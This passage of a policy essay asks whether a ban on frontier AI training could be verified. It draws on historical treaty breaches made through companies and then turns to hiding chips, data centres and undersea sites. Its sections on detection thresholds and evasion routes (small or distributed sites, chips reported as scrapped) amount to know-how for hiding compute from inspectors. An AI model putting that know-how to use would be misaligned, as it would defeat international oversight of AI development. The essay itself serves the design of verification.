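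They offer no direct evidence of a Chinese plan to cheat on an AI agreement. Their case rests on these precedents and on China's record in trade, where they accuse it of taking the benefits of agreements while avoiding the obligations. That record is a fair reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence about an agreement in which each side fears the technology itself, because a country that cheats on a trade deal isn't risking its own safety.

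American companies might obey the law when the government wants them to, yet still help the government when it decides to act in secret. After the attacks of September 2001, large telephone companies helped the National Security Agency collect Americans' communications without the court orders that surveillance law normally required, though one company, Qwest, refused. The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005, about four years after it began. Congress responded in 2008 by protecting the companies from lawsuits over their help.

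American companies have also provided cover for operations abroad. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine using a ship that Howard Hughes's companies had publicly presented as a deep-sea mining vessel. Newspapers exposed the operation the next year. People who work on classified contracts face prison if they talk, so the respect for the law that can stop a government from breaking a rule can also help it keep a secret.

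None of these programmes breached an arms control treaty, and Dodge and Hochberg could reply that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" on such treaties. A free press and an independent Congress make exposure more likely. An American president planning a covert breach would have to expect leaks, lawsuits and perhaps a hostile majority after the next election. The United States would probably find a long breach harder to hide than China would, although Crypto AG lasted for decades under two democracies. We can't judge how much harder from the known cases, because they don't include programmes that were never exposed.

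Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification close to impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. According to a footnote, Claude wrote most of the section that contains this argument. The argument is a serious problem for rules about how people use AI, but a weaker objection to limits on training, which depend on counting chips. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips and chipmaking tools, which also requires governments to know where the hardware goes. They admit that the present controls have gaps, and cite cases of smuggling. If governments can close those gaps well enough for this policy to work, inspectors could use some of the same methods under a ban.

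The other half of the claim assumes that Beijing can direct its companies at will, which is only sometimes true. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market debut of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them in public. But it is much harder to control thousands of less famous companies and the local officials who depend on them for growth and jobs. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. In Wuhan, district officials backed a planned 128 billion yuan chip factory whose founders had almost no experience in the industry, and the project collapsed in 2020.

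These weaknesses could help or harm a ban. A central government would have trouble cheating through eager local officials and publicity-hungry start-ups, and would probably need a closed project like the one in Shenzhen. But a breach could still happen on its territory even if it wanted to comply. A city could give its favourite AI company cheap power and warn it before inspections, without any order from Beijing. Foreign intelligence agencies might find the company's data centre and still be unable to tell whether China's leaders had known about it.

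## Past treaties that governments broke with the help of companies

Germany, the Soviet Union and Iran each broke an arms control agreement by working through an organisation that looked like an ordinary business. Japan came closer to hedging between the world wars, when its navy helped pay for ocean liners that it could later turn into aircraft carriers.

### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

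The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919 after losing the First World War, forbade it to have submarines or an air force. Allied officers stayed in the country to inspect its factories and bases.

In July 1922, German shipbuilders founded Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), a design office in The Hague. Its engineers worked under Hans Techel, who had led the submarine designers at the arms manufacturer Krupp since 1907, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. IvS supplied submarine designs to foreign navies and shipyards, which kept German engineers in practice without any forbidden work taking place in Germany. The Allied inspectors had no authority over a Dutch company.

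The German navy ministry put money into IvS in 1925, according to RealClearHistory's *Here's How U-Boats, Crews Were Prepped for Action* (2022). Turkey ordered two submarines, and the German navy wanted its own serving sailors and engineers to help test them. Prosecutors at the Nuremberg trials later presented the navy's outline for a history of these years. The outline, which appears in PHDN's trial transcript *27 Nov. 45* (1945), lists submarine construction in Spain from 1927, a 250-ton boat in Finland, and preparations for assembling submarines quickly.

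According to the outline, the navy also hid this work from its own country's cabinet and parliament until the "Lohmann case". Captain Walter Lohmann managed secret navy funds, and in 1927 a newspaper revealed that he had put some of the money into a failing film company. The navy closed some projects and carried on with others. From 1928 the cabinet tacitly approved the work, but parliament still didn't know about it.

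Hitler's government needed far more money after 1933 and used a shell company to hide how much it was spending. *A Macro-Financial Analysis of Camouflaged Sovereign Borrowing*, by Haas, Reimer and colleagues, describes how five leading German companies set up the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft, or Mefo. Staff from the central bank and the armed forces ran it. An arms manufacturer sent its bill to Mefo, which promised to pay later. The central bank guaranteed the promise, so the manufacturer could exchange it for cash at once.

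Mefo had capital of 1 million Reichsmarks and owed 12 billion. Anyone who saw both figures would have known that it was not a normal company. However, a bank that handled only a few of its bills could not see the total. The Nuremberg prosecutors argued that secrecy was one of the scheme's main advantages, because other ways of borrowing would have produced public figures on the size of the rearmament (PHDN, *23 Nov. 45*, 1945).

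The Allies knew a good deal about the earlier work. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018), a history of the German air force's secret growth, reports that inspectors made more than 800 visits in six weeks in the autumn of 1924. However, the German army's liaison office obstructed them, and staff at many sites knew they were coming. The inspectors also wasted time on rumours, including one about baby carriages that could be reassembled into machine guns. Meanwhile, German pilots were training at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors couldn't go.

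When the Allies withdrew the inspectors in January 1927, the final report said that Germany had never intended to disarm. The Battleground's *the biggest failure ever* (2023), a review of R. T. Howard's book *Spying on the Reich*, says that much British, French and Polish intelligence on Germany came from careful reading of generally available sources. In 1929 a German magazine published an article about secret military aviation. A court convicted the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, and the article's author of betraying military secrets, which suggested that the article was accurate.

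Germany mainly gained time. In June 1935 it commissioned its first new submarine, eleven days after Britain had signed an agreement allowing it to have them. The boat built in Finland had served as a prototype. But although Germany had designs and trained engineers, it still had to build a fleet, and it had only 57 submarines when war began in 1939.

### The Soviet Union under the Biological Weapons Convention

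The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, soon after deciding to expand its own programme.

A secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). Biopreparat was nominally a civilian enterprise that made drugs and vaccines. Like other Soviet enterprises, it belonged to the state, so it was a company only in a loose sense. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it had about forty research and production sites, and its staff split their efforts roughly evenly between new weapons and medical treatments, so a visitor could have seen plenty of real medical research.

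The Soviet state paid generously and told its scientists as little as possible. In 1974 the defence ministry offered the chemist Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 scientists. He thought he was setting up a centre for basic research and learned its real purpose only when it was running, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Zilinskas reports that the programme was more secret than the nuclear weapons programme, because the Soviet Union could admit to having nuclear weapons.

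Soviet officials also told the scientists that the United States was doing the same work, but President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and journalists had watched the weapons being destroyed. When Soviet officials toured a former American weapons laboratory in 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks Soviet supporters of the programme probably argued that the Americans had moved the work into private companies and universities. If so, the false belief that the United States was cheating through its companies helped to justify the Soviet Union's own violations through Biopreparat.

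According to Zilinskas, senior intelligence officials probably knew the accusation was false, so it may also have been a way to win funding. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who did much to persuade the leadership, reportedly said that the Communist Party would pay for one weapon but not for ten drugs. The quotation may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological warfare and used it to gain influence and money for science.

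Western suspicion grew after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The CIA blamed weapons research, which the Kremlin denied. Proof came in 1989, when Pasechnik defected to Britain. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says that the full size of the programme became clear only after he and, in 1992, another senior scientist had defected. It had involved nearly 50 nominally civilian institutes and factories and five military ones. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, but Russian officials have since resumed calling the programme defensive.

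The Soviet Union gained nothing obvious from building the largest biological weapons programme in the world, and Ovchinnikov and his colleagues may have benefited more than their country did. No major war came in which the Soviet Union might have used the weapons, and they couldn't deter anyone because it denied having them.

### Iran under nuclear safeguards

Iran's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) allowed it to enrich uranium but required it to report its nuclear material and the sites where it used that material. Iran didn't have to declare a workshop that only made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium gas by spinning it. It broke the agreement when it tested a centrifuge in that workshop with unreported uranium.

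After 1995, Iran developed centrifuges mainly at a workshop belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. The company used 1.9 kilograms of imported uranium gas in tests between 1999 and 2002. *Kalaye* means "goods", and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* suggests that Iran chose the name as a disguise. Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, says the company was reportedly registered as a watch factory.

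Iran's atomic energy organisation ran the centrifuge programme itself, so there was no subsidy to a private business for outsiders to discover. The government protected the workshop by delaying inspections and giving false explanations. Two IAEA reports, both titled *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June and November 2003), show how these tactics failed.

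In August 2002, news reports described two secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The following February, the IAEA asked about Kalaye Electric because of information in open sources. Iran said that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never used nuclear material. The inspectors had several reasons to doubt this:

- **Missing gas.** In March they found that a cylinder of uranium gas weighed less than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kilograms had escaped through leaking valves.
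- **An unlikely history.** Iran claimed to have designed its centrifuges from simulations and tests without uranium. The IAEA sent experts to ask how the programme could have come so far that way.
- **Particles.** Iran initially refused to let inspectors visit the workshop. It admitted them to part of it in March and all of it in May, and allowed them to take samples in August. The samples contained enriched uranium that matched nothing on Iran's declared inventory, even though Iran had already dismantled the test equipment.

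In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas in centrifuges at Kalaye Electric. It also acknowledged that its centrifuge programme was 18 years old. According to the Arms Control Association, it had earlier said the programme began in 1997. Iran blamed the enriched particles on contaminated parts from abroad, and later IAEA analysis largely supported this for the highly enriched particles. The particles were still damaging because Iran had claimed that it developed its centrifuges without foreign help.

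Iran later told the IAEA that a private firm had made a few parts for a more advanced centrifuge. The agency concluded that a military workshop had made them and that Iran had bought other parts abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). Inspectors therefore can't assume that a company did forbidden work just because its government says so.

By February 2003 Iran had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges in its pilot plant at Natanz, and was building a plant for over 50,000. It had enriched very little uranium, and the IAEA said at the time that it had no evidence of a link to nuclear weapons. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a bomb before the end of 2003. Iran gained expertise during the years of secret work and kept it after the inspectors arrived.

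### Japan's convertible ships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers, and the United States and Britain to 135,000 tons each. It also forbade states to prepare merchant ships for weapons in peacetime, except by strengthening their decks for guns. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

From 1933, while a naval treaty still limited its aircraft carriers, the Japanese navy hedged by building several submarine tenders and oilers that it could convert into small carriers. The treaty didn't limit the number of these support ships, and Japan finished converting them only after the carrier limit had ended.

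The best-known convertible ships were two liners, the *Kashiwara Maru* and the *Izumo Maru*. The shipping company Nippon Yusen Kaisha ordered them in the late 1930s, when the treaty no longer bound Japan. The navy paid about 60 percent of the construction cost, and in return the ships had features to ease conversion, such as a stronger main deck and more height between decks.

The liners were public knowledge, but other navies could learn little from the subsidy alone, because the American Merchant Marine Act of 1936 also supported merchant ships that could serve the armed forces in wartime. Only the detailed plans would have shown how close the Japanese design was to an aircraft carrier.

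The navy took over both ships before they were finished and had them in service as carriers less than two years later, by the summer of 1942. A purpose-built carrier of the period, the *Shōkaku*, had taken more than three and a half years to build. The converted liners could each carry about fifty aircraft. They were much slower than the *Shōkaku*, at about 25 knots to its 34, but Japan badly needed them after losing four carriers at the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

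Germany used the same approach with aircraft. As Gordon describes, the Heinkel He 111 entered service with the state airline as a ten-passenger aircraft with a smoking lounge in the middle. The lounge left room for a bomb bay, and the bomber version went into mass production soon after Germany announced its air force in 1935.

An inspector looking for hedging therefore has to judge whether a design makes commercial sense. In a data centre, the equivalent of the smoking lounge might be very fast connections between chips that supposedly only run finished models. The draft ban by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors restrict such connections, whereas the Washington treaty had no inspectors.

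### How long detection took

The delays in the three breaches depend on which events one counts. The table dates the Soviet breach from when the convention took effect and the Iranian one from when the centrifuge programme began. "Proof" means the point at which rival governments could no longer reasonably doubt the breach.

| Breach | Start | Strong suspicion | Proof | Start to suspicion | Suspicion to proof |
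|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German submarines | 1922, IvS founded | 1927, inspectors' final report | 1935, open rearmament | 5 years | 8 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, convention in force | 1979, anthrax outbreak | 1989, Pasechnik's defection | 4 years | 10 years |
| Iranian centrifuges | 1985, programme begins | 2002, news reports | 2003, samples and admission | 17 years | 1 year |

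The figures depend on the dates and cases chosen. French officials were alarmed well before 1927. If the Iranian breach began in 1999, with the first test of a centrifuge using uranium gas, suspicion took only three years to arise. The figures exclude the Japanese liners because nobody hid them, and the Mefo bills because they concealed the size of a rearmament that Germany announced within two years.

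The second delay was shortest where inspectors could follow up their suspicions. In Iran they could weigh cylinders and eventually take samples. They had no such rights in the Soviet Union, and the Allies had withdrawn their inspectors from Germany by the time the suspicion appeared in an official report. Three cases can't prove that access shortened the delay, but the inspectors' work in Iran makes it plausible. The MIRI draft is weak on access because it would let the United States and China each block an inspection of a suspicious site on their own territory.

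Thirteen years or more passed between the start of each breach and proof of it, but the violators worked slowly and none had gained a decisive lead by then. The delay matters mainly in comparison with breakout time, the time a violator needs to gain such a lead. Breakout time could be much shorter for AI because a country under the MIRI draft would already own the chips. If it were only a few years, a ban on AI could not survive delays like these.

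### When governments saw and did nothing

Better detection would probably have changed little in Germany's case. The Allies' own inspectors reported that Germany had evaded the treaty, and London and Paris largely ignored them. Gordon explains that the report contained no single conclusive piece of evidence. Even when the evidence is stronger, a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can ask for more proof.

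The Spectator Australia, in another review of Howard's book, says that dislike and suspicion between Britain and France also continually hampered their intelligence work on Germany. France was already highly alarmed about German rearmament in the 1920s. In 1935, however, Britain agreed to let Germany build a navy up to 35 percent the size of the British one, with a higher limit for submarines. Britain had known about the breach and legalised much of it in the hope of limiting further rearmament.

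By then Germany no longer wanted to look weak. It repainted transport aircraft to resemble new bombers and flew them over crowds alongside fighters that didn't yet have suitable weapons. Gordon argues that within months British officials went from underestimating the German air force to overestimating it, which may have made them more reluctant to use force. A country caught developing forbidden AI might similarly exaggerate what it could do, and its rivals would have trouble checking the claim.

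In the Soviet case, Britain and the United States responded to Pasechnik's evidence mostly in private. Documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that they protested to Moscow and that Soviet leaders debated how to handle the cover-up. The Spectator (1993) claimed to be the first in the British press to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he arrived. The two governments wanted to preserve their improving relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. A state that found a breach of an AI ban could face the same choice, and might keep quiet to protect a trade deal or a source.

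The response to Iran was quicker. The IAEA's board gave Iran until October 2003 to cooperate fully, and Iran suspended enrichment in November. It resumed in 2006. The inspectors had done their job, but no foreign government had found a way to make the suspension last.

### What known breaches leave out

The historical record includes only the treaty breaches that were discovered, so we can't use it to work out how often violators were caught. If these three breaches were the only serious ones, all of them were eventually discovered, but if there were nine others that stayed secret, three in four were never discovered.

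This also makes recent detection look faster than it is. Suppose half of all breaches take five years to discover and half take twenty. Of the breaches that began ten years ago, we would know only about those that took five years to discover. We would not discover the rest for another ten years, too late to help anyone designing a ban today.

Even the Soviet case is only partly known. Outsiders' information comes mainly from former Biopreparat staff, and the defence ministry's larger and more important part of the programme remains secret, as Zilinskas wrote in an earlier article. A government that kept all its forbidden work inside the army might have fewer leaks, but it would lose the civilian cover that Biopreparat gave the Soviet state, as well as the buildings and staff that a company provides.

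A government that considers cheating and decides against it rarely publishes the discussion, so a list of famous breaches makes cheating look more common than it is. The end of the American biological weapons programme is well documented, but historians of the Soviet breach remember it partly because Soviet officials refused to believe the programme had ended.

Methods of hiding and detecting violations also change. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use a formal model to argue that AI could make secret nuclear programmes harder to detect if it helps violators faster than it helps inspectors. Their results depend on the growth rates they assume, but the general point is sound, so detection times from the 1920s or 1980s are poor forecasts for the 2030s.

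### What carries over to AI companies

An AI company would provide better civilian cover than any of the organisations in these cases. Biopreparat had to run medical research alongside its weapons work, but an AI company could train a forbidden model with the same engineers and chips it uses for ordinary products, so it would not need a separate line of work as cover.

The IvS case shows that a company can also do banned work abroad. Strict inspections in the United States and China would miss a Chinese or American company's project in a country that hadn't joined the ban. Just as the German navy needed cooperative shipyards in Spain and Finland, an AI developer would need a host country with enough chips and electricity. Other governments could watch for chip exports to such a country, which is one reason the MIRI draft seeks as many members as possible.

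People who know about the work may expose it, but possibly only after many years. Pasechnik defected about fifteen years after he agreed to run his laboratory, and the Soviet Union tightly controlled foreign travel. AI researchers move between companies and countries more easily, at least until a government stops them. They would also be harder to mislead, because anyone who runs a very large training project knows roughly how large it is, while Pasechnik could believe for a time that he was building a centre for basic research. A government could still tell its researchers that a rival was cheating, as Soviet officials did.

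AI training leaves less physical evidence than uranium enrichment. Kalaye Electric's workshop still held uranium particles after Iran had removed the centrifuges, but a training run leaves no comparable residue. It uses a lot of electricity while it lasts, and it produces a file that someone can copy or move in minutes. Inspectors would need to catch the run in progress or find reliable records of what the chips had done. Counting chips is more closely comparable to weighing uranium cylinders. Iran reported some uranium as lost in processing when it had used it in secret experiments, and a government or firm hiding chips might similarly report them as scrapped after a failure.

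Most of these companies were also fronts or belonged to the state. Mefo had no real business, and Kalaye Electric only posed as a watchmaker. A leading AI company, by contrast, has shareholders, foreign customers and competitors who study its releases. Krupp and Nippon Yusen Kaisha are closer precedents because they had commercial interests of their own. But Krupp moved the forbidden design work to a separate office abroad, and Nippon Yusen Kaisha's liners broke no treaty, so neither case shows whether a large company could carry out a long breach within its ordinary operations.

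## Whether the computing hardware for a forbidden project could be hidden

A training run leaves so little physical evidence that inspectors would have to look for the chips. How hard the chips are to find depends mainly on the size of the project. A run that barely breaks the agreement needs about a hundredth as many chips as one that could match a leading model of 2025.

### The scale of a forbidden training run

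During training, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or about 40 percent of the rate that the MIRI paper assumed for low-precision arithmetic. A thousand of them would reach the draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Training Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. To match that, 100,000 H100s would need about 133 days.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). The table scales this figure and the 2025 chip price up and down.

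| H100 chips | Price | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | 0.13 MW | 289 days | 364 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 36 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 13 MW | 3 days | 3.6 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 130 MW | 7 hours | 133 days |

A project with 1,000 chips would be much easier to hide than one with 100,000, but its owner might gain very little. A run just over the limit uses a third of the compute that DeepSeek-V3 took, so the result would probably be worse than models that everyone could still use legally. To get ahead of the frozen systems by training a new model from scratch, a violator would need a project closer in scale to the bottom row, or much better methods.

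Improving an existing model takes less computing power than training a new one. The draft forbids post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and 1,000 H100s would pass that limit in less than three days. A government that only wanted a better hacking system might be satisfied with such a project, so inspectors couldn't ignore small sites altogether.

### Following the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing misuse of the chips at declared sites, making sure every new chip goes to such a site, and finding hidden chips. They think this last task is the most likely to fail, because it gets much harder as the number of chips needed for a breach falls.

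New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The supply chain depends on TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If inspectors lost track of new chips, the coalition could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips at present. Even if smaller factories became good enough to make them, those factories would be easier to find than the data centres that used their chips.

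Chips sold before the agreement are the weak point. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If these chips were as fast as H100s and were gathered in one place, they could repeat the Grok-3 training run in about two weeks. They are probably spread among many owners, and anyone who tried to collect them would attract attention, but a hidden project would need only a tenth of them.

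Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for just 15 percent of the chips, although it covers only sites big enough to confirm from public sources. Under a ban, owners would have to declare their chips, so the records should be much better. But even a census that missed only 1 percent of the 20.2 million chips would miss 202,000, enough for two projects the size of Grok-3.

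William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, is more optimistic. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, he points out that AI chips are expensive and that companies report buying them to the tax authorities to claim large deductions. This is a good reason to expect honest records when a company has nothing to hide from its own government, but it is less reassuring when that government, which runs the tax office, is helping the company cheat. Foreign inspectors would have to compare the tax office's files with the manufacturers' sales records.

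An alternative is to build location checks into new chips. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret cryptographic key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. They also discuss fitting a second processor beside existing chips, but inspectors would first need to find those chips.

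Chips can disappear from ordinary sales records through smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and sellers are supposed to know where their products are going. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At the price of an H100, that would be about 5,000 chips, five times as many as the small project needs.

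These figures come from a system that doesn't track each chip from the factory, so they don't show that such tracking would fail. Smugglers also had to deceive only the exporting country, whereas inspectors under a ban could look for the chips at their destination. The figures matter most for the start of an agreement, when inspectors would inherit records that were already wrong and a government might have secret chips that it acquired years before signing.

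### Finding the buildings

If inspectors can't account for all the chips, they have to look for the places that might contain them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size.

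Much of the difference comes from cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which would look odd beside a building that small. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same air-cooled equipment as a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

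Infrared images can show heat that ordinary photographs miss. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider such images most useful when combined with inspections of suspicious sites. Heat alone doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips, and they expect difficulty with data centres that are underwater or otherwise well concealed. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but a country can refuse them entry to its airspace.

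Electricity records could also help inspectors find a data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount. This is a manageable list, but other kinds of sites also have large, steady loads. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Looking for a load of 130 MW would narrow the search considerably, but wouldn't show what the electricity was for. A search for a load of 0.1 MW would have to cover millions of ordinary commercial customers.

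Inspectors would also rely on honest records from the utility, and a site with its own power supply might not appear in them. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of power from naval reactors, for example. In that case, inspectors would need to ask why a shipyard or naval base had so much generating capacity.

A data centre needs many specialised components besides its chips, so suppliers' documents might reveal an undeclared project. Investigators could look for equipment orders that don't match any declared site. This works best against large sites that buy from foreign companies. A small project could use equipment that also goes into ordinary data centres, and a domestic supplier might help its government hide the project. Social media posts, building permits and local news can provide some of the missing evidence, but small sites leave less of it.

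Inspections can settle suspicions that images and records raise but can't resolve. Inspectors can count chips, check a declared building for hidden rooms, and use security cameras to watch for chips being removed afterwards. But they have to know which building to visit and get permission to enter it.

Informants may know about a site even if it looks ordinary. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower protection would probably work well, and these methods can reveal a project's purpose as well as its location. But a smaller project needs fewer employees and so has fewer potential informants. The cases of Biopreparat and Crypto AG also show that inspectors might wait a long time for an informant to come forward.

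All these methods work less well against a government that is trying to hide something. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although they think a site of the larger size would be difficult to hide. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single public analysis, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

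A violator might also use distributed training, in which chips in several data centres train one model, though this is slower and more complex. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with 5,000 chips each. Twenty of these would have 100,000 chips in total, yet each would draw only about 6.5 MW, below the range in which Clymer's classifier worked. The project would need more staff and equipment in more places, so inspectors would have more chances to find one part of it, but they might mistake that part for a much smaller breach.

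### Data centres under the sea

An underwater data centre is a sealed container of computers on the seabed, with a cable to shore for power and data. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates others commercially near Hainan. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser asked whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100s underwater. They reviewed existing sites, compared the construction work with that on land, and roughly estimated the heat and noise that monitors could detect.

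They estimate that the project would need 150 to 200 MW, slightly more than Scher and Thiergart's figure. With 2 MW in each container, it would need 75 to 100 containers spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares. Undersea power cables already carry larger loads, and the sea provides cooling. But repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, training on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about once every half hour.

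Some of these faults require a person to replug or clean a connection. Microsoft's sealed container had far fewer server failures than a comparable site on land, but its operators couldn't repair failed machines until they brought it to the surface. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could compensate with many spare chips and connections, though the project would be expensive and slow.

Their calculation for heat uses a simple balance:

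temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of the water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

Suppose 200 MW of heat enters seawater across a site 100 metres wide and mixes to a depth of 10 metres. With a current of 0.17 metres per second, the water warms by 0.3 °C, which is hard to distinguish from natural variation. Currents in open coastal water are usually faster, so a satellite would probably detect nothing unusual. But in a calm lake the rise could be about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm surface layer mixes less with the water below.

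Sound is a somewhat more promising way to detect the site. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a listening device could detect the site from 5 to 20 kilometres away. In most cases the device would have to be inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce similar sounds, so inspectors might need to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to identify the source. This would be difficult to do secretly, and the agreement would probably need to permit it.

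Inspectors would have their best chance of finding an undersea site during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need pressure-resistant hulls similar to those of such a site. About 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of these can handle the power cables. The ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify any that stop broadcasting. Once the site was finished, repeated visits by repair ships might still reveal it.

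Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are possible but less likely than underground ones or data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings. Their calculations are rough and assume 2 MW per container, which is more than outsiders have verified in any underwater deployment. They also consider only the large project. By their figures, 1,000 chips could fit in one container, but anyone with so few could more easily use an ordinary building. Searching the seabed would therefore be worthwhile mainly for inspectors who already had good coverage on land.

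### How better algorithms shrink the target

As training methods improve, inspectors may need to find smaller projects every year. Suppose a secret project has only a tenth of the compute that once produced a frontier model. If training efficiency triples each year, the project can match that model after about 2.1 years. More generally, if the project has 1/R of the original compute and efficiency rises by a factor of e each year, the wait in years is

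t = log R ÷ log e

The table covers Barnett's range of 3 to 60 and adds a slower rate of 1.5 for a project that can't keep up with the recent pace.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

If methods become three times as efficient each year, 1,000 H100s could do after about four years what 100,000 did at the start. The project would shrink from a 130 MW site that satellites can probably find to one that could pass for a hotel or hospital. But the violator would only have caught up with the frozen models, and would need more compute or still better methods to overtake them.

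A ban could slow the improvement by restricting research. The regime Barnett describes would restrict work on general AI ability and on distributed training, because both make the chip controls less effective. Existing publications would remain available, but the secret project would have fewer new discoveries to copy.

Chinese AI developers seem to benefit a good deal from copying American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind without distillation and other ways of following American developers closely. Under an effective ban, nobody would publicly demonstrate which new techniques worked.

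Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. In one scenario, Gan assumes that a follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. It would take that long because the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes. These assumptions imply that 81 percent of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's discoveries, but that figure is not a measurement.

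Developers use most of their research compute for experiments, so a secret project with few chips could try fewer ideas. It would also have fewer researchers to choose from, and they couldn't openly ask specialists elsewhere for help. These are good reasons to doubt that it could sustain the industry's recent rate of improvement. It is unclear how much slower its progress would be, because nobody has observed a frontier AI developer spend years working in isolation.

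More chips could make up for some of this. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months even while countries observe a pause, so a follower that breaks the pause after two years needs 5.7 months to catch up, instead of the 12 it would have needed at the start. A country could therefore hedge effectively by continuing to add permitted training chips.

### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips suitable for training. They would instead make inference-only chips, which can run finished models but can't perform all the operations training needs. Some of these chips could have an approved model's design and parameters permanently built into their circuits. The older chips would gradually go out of service,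 and the pause might last ten years.

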